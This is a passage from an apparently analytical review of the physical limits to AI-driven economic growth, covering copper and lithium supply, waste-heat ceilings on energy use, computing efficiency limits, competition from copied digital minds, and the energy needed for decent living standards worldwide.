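Data centres probably account for only a small part of the copper gap. The IEA projected in April that their annual electricity use will rise by 465 TWh by 2030, equivalent to 53 gigawatts of continuous power. At about 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, a typical industry estimate, this growth would require 1.6 million tonnes over five years, or 1.4% of mine output in that time. Spare capacity, power stations and grid connections would require more copper.

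Robots could eventually need much more copper. If a humanoid robot contains 5 kilograms, a billion of them would need 5 million tonnes, which is less than three months of mining. The 100 trillion robots that Davidson and Hadshar think sunlight could power would need 500 billion tonnes, a hundred times all expected copper resources, so manufacturers would have to build them with almost no copper.

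### How long a mine takes, and what poorer ore costs

*Estimation of the quantity of metals to phase out fossil fuels* (Michaux, 2024) cites IEA figures showing that major copper mines took an average of 16 years to go from discovery to production over the past two decades. At that pace, a deposit found today would start producing around 2042, six years after Musk expects money to lose its purpose. Construction usually takes only the last few years. If robots cut it from four years to one, the average would still be 13 years unless exploration, planning and permits became faster too. Expanding an existing mine is quicker than opening a new one.

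Companies tend to mine the best ore first, and poorer ore means crushing more rock for the same amount of metal. The table assumes that crushing and grinding take 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock and that no copper is lost.

| Copper content of the rock | Rock per tonne of copper | Electricity for crushing and grinding |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 tonnes | 2 megawatt-hours |
| 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 4 megawatt-hours |
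| 0.1% | 1,000 tonnes | 20 megawatt-hours |
| 0.0028% (ordinary rock) | About 36,000 tonnes | About 700 megawatt-hours |

Cheap solar power could make ore with 0.1% copper affordable. At $50 per megawatt-hour, grinding it would cost $1,000 per tonne of copper, which sold for about $10,000 in 2025. For ordinary rock, grinding alone would cost about $36,000 per tonne of copper, and the copper is much harder to separate because it is inside the crystals of other minerals. Even with free electricity, supplying today's copper output from ordinary rock would require moving about 820 billion tonnes of rock a year, nearly eight times all the raw materials people now extract.

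### Tesla and Michaux on an all-electric world

Tesla's *Master Plan Part 3* (2023) concludes that replacing fossil fuels everywhere poses no "insurmountable resource challenges". It calculates the cheapest mix of wind, solar power and storage for the United States, using four years of hourly data, and multiplies the result by six to represent the world. The plan needs 30 terawatts of wind and solar power and about 164 million tonnes of copper, which is 17% of present copper reserves, or seven years of mining.

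Michaux, who works at the Geological Survey of Finland, reaches the opposite conclusion. He finds that reserves and resources of copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt, graphite and vanadium are "manifestly inadequate" for even one generation of equipment. He estimates that mining enough lithium would take thousands of years at the 2019 rate.

Most of the difference comes from storage. Tesla's plan includes 46 TWh of stationary batteries, enough for about six hours of average demand. To cover longer periods of weak sun and wind, it calls for so many solar panels and wind turbines that about a third of their output is wasted. The plan also includes 642 TWh of hydrogen stored underground, so hydrogen producers can stop using electricity when it is scarce.

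Michaux thinks six hours of storage is far too little because solar power is weak for months in winter. He calculates four amounts of storage, from 6 hours to 12 weeks of wind and solar output, and assumes that batteries provide all of it. He also assumes that the batteries contain about 2.06 kilograms of copper per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.25 in Tesla's. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

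| Storage | Energy stored | Copper with Michaux's batteries | Copper with Tesla's batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26 TWh | 53 million tonnes | 6 million tonnes |
| 48 hours plus 10% | 226 TWh | 466 million tonnes | 57 million tonnes |
| 28 days | 2,878 TWh | 5.9 billion tonnes | 720 million tonnes |
| 12 weeks | 8,634 TWh | 17.8 billion tonnes | 2.2 billion tonnes |

With Tesla's batteries, even four weeks of storage would fit within copper reserves. Tesla's copper figure is also more plausible for modern cells, where most of the copper is a foil about 6 micrometres thick. A square metre of this foil weighs 54 grams and typically supports about 0.22 kilowatt-hours of storage, so the cells need roughly 0.24 kilograms of foil per kilowatt-hour.

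Lithium is a bigger problem for very large batteries. Tesla's batteries use an average of about 0.1 kilograms of lithium per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 28 days of storage would take about 285 million tonnes, but geologists had identified only around 115 million by early 2025. Michaux is therefore right that lithium batteries could not store a month of the world's wind and solar power with the resources known today.

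But electricity companies don't need batteries for this. The Royal Society's *Large scale electricity storage report* estimates that a British grid running on wind and solar would need 60 to 100 TWh of hydrogen storage, and says Britain has enough suitable salt deposits to store hydrogen in underground caverns. With yearly demand of 570 TWh, that is 38 to 64 days' worth, before counting the energy lost when hydrogen is turned back into electricity. This supports Michaux on the need for long storage but undermines his conclusion about metals. Ahmed makes a similar criticism in *Debating the transition*, that Michaux's whole argument depends on assuming about a month of battery storage.

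Michaux also exaggerates how much storage a long shortage requires. He takes the 12-week figure from a study of German weather, which found that several poor periods can follow each other before storage has time to refill. But wind turbines and solar panels keep producing some power during those weeks. If they met 70% of demand, storage would have to supply the other 30%, or about 25 days of total demand.

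Combining wind and solar power helps too. Michaux's data for a large grid in the eastern United States show that solar farms produced 10% of their maximum output in December 2022 and 31% in June. Wind farms did best in the colder months, so the average of the two varied only from 17% to 34%. Michaux calculates the storage needed for each source separately, but suggests studying how wind could make up for weak winter sun.

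Tesla's plan also has weaknesses. It assumes energy demand stays at the 2019 level and counts no copper for power lines. Salt caverns are unevenly distributed, so some countries would need more expensive storage. InsideEVs' *Tesla's Master Plan Part 3 May Cost More Than Anticipated Per Benchmark* reports an industry analyst's view that the cost estimates are probably too low. Still, even three times as much copper as the plan counts would use only half of present reserves. Tesla's conclusion holds for an electric version of today's economy, and copper would probably not prevent a considerably richer one. The speed of mining is a more serious problem, and Tesla names skilled workers and permits as the main constraints.

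### Rarer metals

In *Materealistic?*, Mutke, Finke and colleagues (2026) checked 59 published plans for a European energy system with very low emissions. They calculated how much of 19 materials would be needed for the solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and other equipment. The 19 did not include copper. They then compared these amounts with 5.6% of world reserves, matching Europe's share of world population.

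Most of the plans exceeded Europe's share of gallium, indium, iridium and tellurium reserves, often about tenfold. A minority exceeded its share of silver, selenium and vanadium reserves. Reserves can grow, but Mutke and colleagues give a good reason to expect slow growth for some of these metals. Tellurium, for example, is mainly a by-product of refining copper, so copper companies would hardly mine more copper if the price of tellurium doubled.

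These shortages would limit particular technologies more than clean energy as a whole. Gallium, indium, selenium and tellurium go into thin-film solar panels, but the silicon panels that dominate the market need none of them as main ingredients. Silicon panels do use silver, but manufacturers can replace much of it with copper. One type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs iridium, but other types work without it.

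IVL's *Europe's requirements for critical metals are unsustainable* (2025) is more pessimistic. The Swedish institute estimates that the European Commission's scenarios would take 15% to 60% of the world's supplies of critical metals. If everyone used as much per person, the world would need roughly 3 to 11 times those supplies. This counts against the high-income claim if everyone copies Europe's current plans, which rely on expanding renewable energy and electrifying most of the economy. Other designs could need much less of the scarcest metals.

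### Substitution, recycling and AI

Simon's argument about substitutes fits copper well. Besides aluminium for wiring, Flanagan lists optical fibre for telecommunications and plastic for water pipes. Substitution can be fast. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel, grew from a small share of the electric-car market to nearly half by 2024. But a substitute can make another material scarcer, and these batteries still need lithium.

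Recycling is most useful once an economy stops growing. Copper that people scrap today entered use about 35 years ago, when demand was lower. If recyclers recover a fraction *r* of it and demand has grown at a rate *g*, recycling can meet this share of demand:

*r* ÷ (1 + *g*)³⁵

With 80% recovery, recycling meets 80% of demand in an economy with no growth, 28% at 3% growth and 3% at 10% growth. In 2025, American recyclers recovered 160,000 tonnes of copper from discarded products, about 7% of the country's consumption. That share is low partly because the United States exports a lot of scrap. Factory offcuts supplied far more, but they only return metal that manufacturers had just bought.

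The long-term outlook is better, because a rich world could need less copper mining than the world does today once it had built up its stock. Ten billion people with 200 kilograms of copper each would scrap about 57 million tonnes a year. If recyclers recovered 80% of that, mines would need to supply only 11 million tonnes, half of today's output. The remaining 3.4 billion tonnes of expected resources would then last about 300 years.

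AI could help companies find ore, but there are few measured results. KoBold Metals, an American company, uses AI to decide where to drill at Mingomba, a rich copper deposit in Zambia. The company plans to produce about 300,000 tonnes a year there in the 2030s, or 1.3% of current world output. Geologists knew about the deposit before KoBold arrived, so Mingomba is better evidence that AI can guide drilling than that it can find new deposits.

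AI has produced more results in the search for new materials. In 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 380,000 stable new crystals, and that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them. In January 2024, Microsoft and an American national laboratory announced that they had used AI to narrow 32 million candidates to 18 in a few days, and had then made a battery material that replaces up to 70% of the lithium with sodium. AI has made the search impressively faster, but a new material saves no lithium until factories can make it cheaply and batteries that contain it last for years.

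### Damage from mining

A mine can ruin a river even when the world has plenty of ore. Ore with 0.5% copper leaves almost 200 tonnes of crushed waste for each tonne of metal, and companies usually store this waste behind dams. In 2019 a waste dam at an iron mine in Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people.

Replacing fossil fuels could reduce the total amount of material extracted. Tesla estimates that its plan would require 3.3 billion tonnes of ore and other raw material a year, while fossil fuel extraction, now 15.5 billion tonnes a year, would fall by about 14 billion. However, Energy Central's *Tesla Master Plan Part 3 teardown* expects mineral extraction to cause more environmental damage and social injustice than fossil fuel extraction. Much depends on where companies mine and how they treat their waste, so comparing tonnages isn't enough to settle the dispute. The benefits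 and harms can also fall on different people, since closing a coal mine in Germany doesn't help a farmer in Chile whose water a copper mine uses.

When people resist the damage mining does locally, they can disrupt the worldwide supply of minerals. In 2023, after mass protests, Panama's Supreme Court struck down the contract for Cobre Panamá, a mine that produced more than 1% of the world's copper, and the government ordered it to close with ore still in the ground. If mining companies want to expand as fast as an AI boom would require, they have a practical reason to use safer waste dams, recycle their water and share more revenue with the people who live nearby.

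## Limits on endless growth: heat, sunlight and the speed of light

Even if companies could open mines and build power lines as fast as they wanted, growth would still run into physical limits. Earth can safely get rid of only so much heat, the Sun gives off a fixed amount of energy, and nothing travels faster than light. Today's economy is far from these limits, but steady growth would reach them surprisingly soon.

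### How soon growth reaches a ceiling

If energy use grows continuously at a rate *r*, the time until it reaches a fixed ceiling is:

time left = ln(ceiling ÷ present use) ÷ *r*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which rises by only 2.3 each time a number gets ten times larger. A ceiling ten times higher therefore allows 115 more years of growth at 2% a year, or 15 more years at 15%.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply this reasoning to a series of ceilings, starting from the world's annual energy use of 633 exajoules (EJ). Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1964, while they put the recent growth of AI's electricity demand at 15%. The table uses their starting point and adds two lower ceilings for waste heat, which all used energy eventually becomes.

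| Ceiling | Multiple of today's energy use | Time left at 2% growth | Time left at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat traps Earth in as much warming as doubled carbon dioxide | 95 | 230 years | 30 years |
| Waste heat sets off a runaway greenhouse effect | 600 to 1,300 | 320 to 360 years | 43 to 48 years |
| Energy use equals all the sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,600 | 450 years | 60 years |
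| Waste heat brings Earth's surface to the boiling point of water | 11,000 | 465 years | 62 years |
| Energy use equals the Sun's whole output | 19 trillion | 1,500 years | 200 years |
| Expansion to new stars would have to exceed the speed of light | Depends on the growth rate | 2,100 years | 240 years |

Growth in energy use can also exhaust fuel supplies. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants could use as fuel, to meet energy demand at today's level for 25 billion years, which is longer than the Sun will last. If energy use grew by 2% a year, the deuterium would run out in about 1,000 years. At 15% a year, it would run out in less than 150 years.

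The last row of the table is calculated for a civilisation that spreads outwards from the Sun and captures the full output of every star it reaches. Its energy supply grows with the volume of a sphere, so increasing that supply by 2% a year requires the radius to grow by about 0.67% a year. Once the radius is 150 light-years, that means adding one light-year every year, so the frontier has to move at the speed of light. After that, growth must slow down, and at a radius of 1,000 light-years it cannot exceed 0.3% a year.

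This is a decisive argument against endless growth in energy use, but it hardly affects the high-income claim, because even ten times today's use is far below every ceiling in the table.

### The claim that AI could boil Earth in 67 years

Nachtrieb and Smith's best-known result is that, if energy use grew at AI's rate of 15% a year, waste heat would bring Earth's surface to 100°C in 67 years. They call this threshold the Kelvin limit. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that all of the world's energy use grows at that rate, including cars, furnaces and home heating. A blog post about the paper, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), mistakes the starting figure for the energy used by data centres alone, which is easy to do because the growth rate is data centres' own.

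Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than 0.3% of the 633 EJ. If data centres' energy use alone grew by 15% a year, it would reach the same threshold in about 106 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also list reasons why growth might slow long before then, such as rising electricity prices and a shortage of human-written text for training AI models.

A smaller problem is that their calculation appears to start from 255 kelvin (−18°C), the temperature at which Earth radiates heat into space, while the boiling point they use as a threshold applies to the surface. The surface averages about 288 kelvin (15°C) because greenhouse gases keep it warmer. Starting from 288 kelvin shortens the 67 years to 62.

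Boiling is also a poor threshold, because the climate would become unbearable much earlier. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) considers the runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming evaporates water and the vapour traps more heat. Climate models suggest that this would start if Earth received 10% to 21% more sunlight. If waste heat has the same effect as sunlight, energy use growing at 2.3% a year could reach that point in about 300 years.

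### How much warming waste heat causes

Today's energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface (Balbi and Lingam, 2024, *Waste Heat and Habitability*). The greenhouse gases people have added to the air have a warming effect of 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Waste heat already warms large cities noticeably, but its effect on the whole planet is negligible.

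The heating from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, nearly 4 watts per square metre, is a more useful threshold than boiling. Waste heat would reach it at roughly 95 times today's energy use. Balbi and Lingam's simple formula gives about 1.1°C of warming for this amount of heat, but it leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour. With those included, climate scientists' best estimate for doubled carbon dioxide is about 3°C.

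If data centres alone grew, at 15% a year, they would reach this level in about 70 years and use 95 times as much energy as the whole world does today. Growth would probably slow before then, but a company that plans for decades of 15% growth on Earth is planning for more growth than the climate could withstand.

Waste heat does not undermine the high-income claim. If energy use rose tenfold, in line with Binder's target for output, and all of the energy came from fusion, the heat would amount to about 0.4 watts per square metre, a tenth of the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. It would warm the planet by roughly 0.3°C. That would do real harm, but much less than the warming fossil fuels have already caused.

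In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) propose AI's heat as a tenth planetary boundary and warn of ecological collapse within 6.5 years. To get this figure, they take the heat needed to warm the climate another 0.3°C and divide it by the heat Earth now gains each year. But greenhouse gases cause most of that gain, and heat from data centres accounts for only about one part in 12,500.

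Zhu and Zhu accept that AI's direct heat is a minor factor today, but suggest that rapid AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. By their own figures, AI would have to release, on average over those years, at least ten times as much heat as all the energy people now use. The greenhouse effect drives the countdown, and AI contributes mainly through the fossil fuels that power stations burn for data centres.

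### Why the source of energy matters

Burning fossil fuels or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel, and all of it adds to Earth's heat. Fusion would do the same, as would solar power collected in space and beamed down, because that sunlight would have missed Earth. A data centre in orbit that sends down only its answers avoids heating Earth this way, since its radiators release the heat directly into space.

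Solar panels on the ground usually add much less heat. Sunlight that falls on a dark field turns into heat whether or not a panel first converts it into electricity for a computer. The only extra heat comes from light that the panel absorbs but the ground would have reflected into space.

Suppose solar panels reflect 10% of the sunlight and turn 25% of it into electricity. On farmland that used to reflect 15%, they absorb an extra 5% of the sunlight, so the added heat is a fifth of the electricity they produce. On bright desert that used to reflect 35%, they absorb an extra 25%, so the added heat equals the electricity. Builders can reduce the added heat per unit of electricity by using more efficient panels or by putting them on dark roofs instead of pale sand.

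If perfect solar panels covered the whole planet and absorbed all the sunlight that reaches it, including the 30% that Earth now reflects, Balbi and Lingam's formula implies warming of about 27°C, before any feedbacks. People would make the planet too hot to live on long before they could use all that sunlight. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid rise of about 6°C might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity.

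People could offset some waste heat by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. This might help a large economy that had stopped growing, but Abbot and Malani point out that it would do little for one that kept growing. Blocking all sunlight would postpone boiling by only about 22 years at 2% growth and would kill nearly all plants.

Moving industry off Earth would let growth continue far longer, since the next limit is the Sun's whole output, but the table shows that it still could not continue forever. At 2% growth, energy use would rise from the equivalent of all the sunlight that reaches Earth to the Sun's whole output in about 1,100 years.

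### Can value grow when energy use cannot?

Economists can reply that GDP measures value, not energy use. A better novel, for example, takes no more paper than a worse one. If people keep finding ways to get more value from the same energy, the economy could continue to grow after energy use stops growing.

The physicist Tom Murphy thinks this can work only for a while. He first made the argument in a blog post, *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), which recreates his dinner conversation with an economics professor. His later version, *Limits to economic growth* (2022), starts with an economy in which half of all spending goes on physical things such as food, energy and materials. The supply of these then stops growing, while the economy as a whole keeps growing tenfold each century.

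After 100 years, physical things would make up 5% of the economy, and after 200 years 0.5%. Eventually a tiny fraction of anyone's income would buy all the food and energy they could want. Murphy finds this absurd, because these things are essential and their supply is fixed, so one rich person could buy the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must settle at some minimum, which then limits how large the rest of the economy can grow. If the share cannot fall below 25%, for example, the economy can only double.

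An essential good can be practically free, as air is, but only while there is more of it than people want. Murphy's argument is therefore strongest when people want more energy than the limit allows. In that case, it is also a good argument against the claim of near-zero prices, at least for goods that take a lot of energy to make.

The economist Robin Hanson found a gap in the argument. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, Hanson accepts that energy may always take a fixed share of income but shows that growth need not stop. He uses a standard formula for how much benefit, *U*, people get from energy, *E*, and everything else, *N*:

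*U* = *E*ᵃ × *N*¹⁻ᵃ

In a competitive market, people spend the share *a* of their income on energy, however large *N* becomes. Suppose *a* is 10% and the energy supply is fixed. If everything else grows tenfold, the benefit grows about eightfold. People are much better off, but they still spend 10% of their income on energy because its price also rises about eightfold.

This refutes Murphy's claim that a minimum share for energy must stop growth, but it does not show that growth will continue, because the formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. If other things replace energy less easily than that, the fixed energy supply caps output, just as physical work does in Jones's weak-links model. Nobody knows which case would apply to an economy thousands of times richer than today's.

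### How far efficiency can go

Abbot and Malani defend the economists' side with historical data. From 1965 to 2020, the world's population grew by 1.54% a year and income per person by 1.73%, while output per unit of energy rose by 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew by about 2.07% a year. If the population stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, income per person could rise by 1.2% a year without any increase in energy use.

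That is a reasonable expectation for the next several decades. Over a thousand years, it would require about 150,000 times as much output from each unit of energy. Murphy points out that many machines are already close to their limits. Electric motors turn 80% to 90% of their electricity into motion, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the physical limit for white light.

Abbot and Malani reply that value does not depend on such machines alone. A new pill that prevents dementia could be extremely valuable and take hardly any energy to produce. This is a good point about how value can rise a great deal, but it doesn't explain how value could rise forever.

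They also model how the time until the heat limit depends on how much harder it gets to find new ideas. With the median estimate across industries, the economy reaches the limit in less than 100 years. With the most optimistic estimate it never does, but with a slightly less optimistic one it does within 200 years. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust any particular date. The optimistic cases are also weak evidence for endless growth, because the model uses a version of Hanson's formula, which puts no ceiling on what people can get from a fixed supply of energy.

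Computing is the best candidate for value that needs almost no energy, and physics limits it too. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

*kT* ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Zhu and Zhu cite an estimate that the logic gates in today's chips typically use about 100,000 times as much.

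Engineers cannot expect to gain all of that. As *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains, a computer could reach Landauer's limit only by working infinitely slowly. Ordinary chips also need a safety margin so that random heat does not flip their switches. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum at about 100*kT* per switching event, which would leave room for roughly a 700-fold improvement. If the efficiency of logic gates doubled every two years, they would reach that minimum in about 19 years.

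Other parts of a computer have more room for energy savings. Fetching a bit from memory takes about 30 times as much energy as a simple arithmetic operation, according to figures in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), so designs that move less data could save a lot. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that erase information. Reversible computers, which keep enough information to run each step backwards, could in principle use less energy, but only by running slowly. Nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

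Even a 700-fold gain would be enormous for AI services and would support cheap AI for everyone. But once computers reach the final limit, whatever it is, a fixed energy supply allows only a fixed number of operations a year. Any further growth in value would then have to come from making each operation more valuable.

Hanson doubts that this could go on for long, so he agrees with Murphy's conclusion for a different reason. If virtual worlds got 4% better every year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. People should then be willing to risk half the value of their present world for a one-in-two-billion chance of the future one, but hardly anyone would. People seem to get less from each further improvement, and designers who have already tried the best ideas have to search longer for the next.

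These limits make endless exponential growth in how well people live very implausible. They don't prove that GDP must stop growing, because statisticians could in principle keep recording small improvements as growth.

### Sharing a finite supply among more minds

How much each person can have also depends on how many people there are. This matters little for biological humans in the near future, since the main forecasts expect the world's population to peak within decades, but it matters much more over longer periods. Abbot and Malani calculate that if the population grew by 1% a year, the heat of human bodies alone would reach the limit in about 1,400 years.

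Digital minds could multiply much faster. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines that scientists learn to copy a human brain into a computer, creating an "upload" that thinks and works as the original person did. Anyone with the hardware could then copy the upload in moments, including its education and skills.

Suppose one upload is a good contract lawyer who considers life worth living on a very low wage. She, or someone who lends her the money, will pay for more copies as long as each can earn more than it costs to run. The copies compete with each other and with every other lawyer, so wages fall until another copy is no longer worth making. A few such people are enough to cause this. Minds that made copies for its own sake would multiply at first but lose out in the long run. Hanson expects the population to come mostly from minds whose copies earn the best long-term return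 on their investments, including investments in further copies and new skills.

Thomas Malthus made a similar argument about humans in 1798. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib, calls Malthus's model a colossal failure for biological people, whose incomes have risen for centuries while their numbers grew. But economic growth had time to outpace population growth because raising and educating a child takes about 20 years, a delay that copying digital minds would remove.

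Suppose the world produced 200 terawatts, ten times today's power use. Shared among ten billion people, that is 20 kilowatts each, about twice what an average American uses now. Suppose also that a digital mind needs 20 watts, as a human brain does. If a population of one million digital minds doubled every year, it would need the entire supply after about 23 years. Making the minds ten times more efficient would delay this by only three years and four months.

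In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that competition could push wages down to what it costs to run a machine, which might be too little for a human to live on. Governments could respond with payments to everyone, but if each payment allowed someone to make more copies of a digital mind, no budget would be large enough. Even the needs claim would then fail, despite ample energy and free robot labour.

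The argument depends on digital minds having their own claim to resources. AI systems can already be copied, but companies run them as tools and decide how many to run. These copies can compete with people for electricity, but a government could tax or limit them without weighing their welfare against that of its citizens. If some digital minds were conscious, the government would have to consider their welfare too. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind might live well on far less than a human needs, so a government that wanted to do the most good with scarce energy could have a strong reason to give it to digital minds.

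Hanson is more optimistic about the humans. Total wealth would grow even as wages fell, so people who owned shares in the new economy could stop working and still get richer. Those who owned nothing would depend on taxes, and he would rather tax copies than ban them. He also doubts that a ban would last, because without a worldwide agreement some country would eventually allow copying. A tax has the same weakness, since owners could move their copies to wherever the rate was lowest.

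## How much energy and material would a good life for everyone take?

The limits on heat and sunlight leave room for a much larger economy than today's, but not for an unlimited one, so it matters how much energy and material people need. Researchers have estimated this for several standards of living, from a small heated home with a school and a hospital within reach to the way people in rich countries live now.

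### Adding up a decent life

*Decent Living Standards* (Rao and Min, 2017) lists the things people need to live decently and not merely survive, including enough food, a home at a comfortable temperature, clean water, clothes, health care, schooling, phones and transport. Other researchers have since set a quantity for each item, multiplied it by the energy needed to supply one unit, and added up the results.

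*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) allows each person 4 kilograms of new clothes a year. Making a kilogram takes about 100 megajoules, so the clothes take 0.4 gigajoules (GJ), roughly the energy in 12 litres of petrol. Supplying 2,100 kilocalories of food a day, at 3 kilojoules per kilocalorie, takes another 2.3 GJ a year. A family of four gets a 60-square-metre home kept at about 20°C, with a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop. Each person gets 50 litres of water a day and can travel 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres a year, with limited use of cars and planes.

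All this comes to 15.3 GJ of final energy per person a year, or 149 EJ for the world in 2050, a third of the 450 EJ used today. The figure is low partly because it assumes the most efficient technology everywhere, including replacing all existing buildings with new low-energy ones. Less advanced technology would raise it to 26 GJ per person, and larger homes, more meat and more flying would raise it to 24 GJ. Both changes together would raise it to 40 GJ, or just under 400 EJ for the world, which is still less than people use now.

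In *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?*, Hickel and Sullivan (2024) combine a newer version of this estimate with one for materials. They find that decent living for 8.5 billion people would take 30% to 44% of current energy use and 29% to 42% of current material use. The United Nations expects more than 9.5 billion people by 2050, so these totals are probably somewhat low. But even ten billion people would need only about 215 EJ with technology that is already common.

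Hickel and Sullivan add that everyone could have three times the decent minimum without the world using more energy than it does now, but only with the most efficient technology. With current technology, three times the minimum would take 549 EJ.

### Building what is missing

Most people do not have everything on the list. Streeck, Veléz-Henao and colleagues (2025), in *Small increases in material stocks to achieve decent living standards globally*, report that 64% of the world's population lack decent transport, 48% lack decent sanitation and 30% lack decent housing. They calculate that filling all such gaps would take about 12% more buildings, infrastructure and machinery, by weight, than the world had in 2015. At recent construction rates, builders could finish by 2030 if they built nothing else.

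People will also build things beyond this minimum. If construction kept favouring those who already have enough, the world would need up to ten times as much new material as the missing buildings contain before everyone reached the minimum. Who gets the new buildings therefore matters far more than the amount of material in the missing ones.

Providing decent living standards to everyone who lacks them could have a small environmental impact. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, estimate that it would take materials equal to 7% of what the world used in 2015 and add 1% to greenhouse gas emissions. Their estimate assumes that electricity is clean, people eat half as much meat, and bicycles replace a quarter of private motor transport.

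### Is the basket too austere?

McElroy and O'Neill think these estimates leave out too much. In *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024), they point out that Rao and Min's list has no beds, cutlery, police, parliament or universities, and includes only nine years of schooling. O'Neill is the ecological economist who applied post-growth ideas to AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much people need.

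A different method starts from what Britain spent in 2012. It cuts each type of spending to the level a scenario allows and traces the effects through the supply chain, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. This captures energy use that a list can easily miss, such as that of an insurer's offices. The method also assumes that people go on using the boilers, cars and power stations of 2012.

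| | Energy per person a year | Working week needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decent living, from Rao and Min's list | 89 GJ | 26 hours |
| "Good life", the minimum that British discussion groups would accept | 165 GJ | 53 hours |
| Actual British consumption in 2012 | 255 GJ | 68 hours |

The working week here is the total labour needed for each living standard, including work done abroad, divided among people who each work for 40 years. Britain could consume 68 hours of labour a week per worker because it imported 59% of that labour.

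The energy figures are probably too high to compare directly with the others. The same method gives almost 490 GJ for the average American, while ordinary energy statistics give about 280 GJ. Imports are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The percentages are more useful. Decent living takes 35% of Britain's energy use with 2012 supply chains, and the good life takes 64%.

In *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland*, Millward-Hopkins, Fisch-Romito and colleagues (2025) compromise between the two methods by keeping the list but adding furniture, cleaning products, public buildings, administration, security and research. They estimate that a decent life in Switzerland took 37 GJ per person in 2020 and would take 19.5 GJ in 2050 under the government's plan for net-zero emissions. They think omissions made earlier estimates perhaps 20% too low. Even at 37 GJ each, ten billion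 people would need 370 EJ, about four-fifths of the energy the world uses today, and most of them live in places that need less heating than Switzerland.

What people consider a need also changes. In 1912 the Austrian writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus estimated that 12 years of work at 35 hours a week could supply one person's basic needs for life. He didn't count modern medicine, computers or household appliances. The amount of energy and material required to meet everyone's needs is finite, but it could be considerably higher in 2100 than it is now.

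### What inequality costs

A world average of 15 GJ would give everyone a decent life only if everyone used exactly their share. In reality, the average has to be well above the minimum for the poorest people to reach it. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If an energy Gini is *G*, the average a country needs is roughly:

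minimum × (1 + *G*) ÷ (1 − *G*)

*Is growth in consumption occurring where it is most needed?* (Millward-Hopkins, Hickel and Nag, 2025) estimates India's minimum energy need at 20.5 GJ per person and its energy Gini at 0.3. Because energy is shared unequally, India would need to average about 38 GJ per person for its poorest people to reach that minimum, but it uses only 17 GJ. Accounting for inequality within countries raises the average need worldwide from 22 GJ to 43 GJ, still below the 55 GJ that people use now. The world as a whole therefore has enough energy even with today's inequality within countries, but half of all countries do not.

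Energy use per person has grown four times faster in countries that already have enough energy than in those that do not. If the trends from 1990–2015 continued in a straight line, India would have enough after 2050 and Bangladesh after 2080, though a period of rapid growth could make these dates much earlier.

Supporters of the decent-living approach answer charges of austerity by saying that the list is a minimum for the poorest, not a limit for everyone else. Switzerland's net-zero plan implies 85 GJ per person in 2050, more than four times the minimum, which would leave plenty of energy for wants beyond basic needs. This is a good reply for one rich country but a weaker one for the whole world, because 85 GJ each for ten billion people would be almost twice what the world uses today.

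### Ten billion people living like Americans

A high-income life for everyone would take much more energy. Americans each use about 280 GJ of primary energy a year. At that rate, ten billion people would use 2,800 EJ a year, 4.4 times today's global total. The table compares standards by final energy, which leaves out the losses in power stations and refineries.

| Standard of living | Final energy per person | Total for ten billion people | Multiple of today's 450 EJ |
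|---|---|---|---|
| Decent minimum, best technology | 15 GJ | 150 EJ | 0.3 |
| Decent minimum, current technology | 22 GJ | 220 EJ | 0.5 |
| The same minimum with today's inequality within countries | 43 GJ | 430 EJ | 1.0 |
| Average of the rich countries | 154 GJ | 1,540 EJ | 3.4 |
| United States | Over 200 GJ | Over 2,000 EJ | Over 4.4 |

Producing 2,800 EJ a year with today's mix of fuels would release about 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide annually, which would use up the remaining carbon budget for 2°C of warming in about six years. An American standard of living for everyone is therefore incompatible with a tolerable climate as long as most of the energy comes from fossil fuels.

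Solar panels on about 1.5% of the world's land could supply the full 2,800 EJ, and the waste heat would be far below the level that threatens the climate. An economy run on electricity would need less energy, perhaps half as much, because electric motors and heat pumps waste much less than engines and boilers.

Building enough solar panels is the harder problem, because supplying 2,800 EJ would take about 265 times as many as the world had in 2025. If the total kept growing by 27% a year, it would reach that number in about 23 years. If the world added only the 600 gigawatts a year that the IEA expects, the total would level off at around 12,000 gigawatts, less than 2% of what is needed, because panels last about 20 years.

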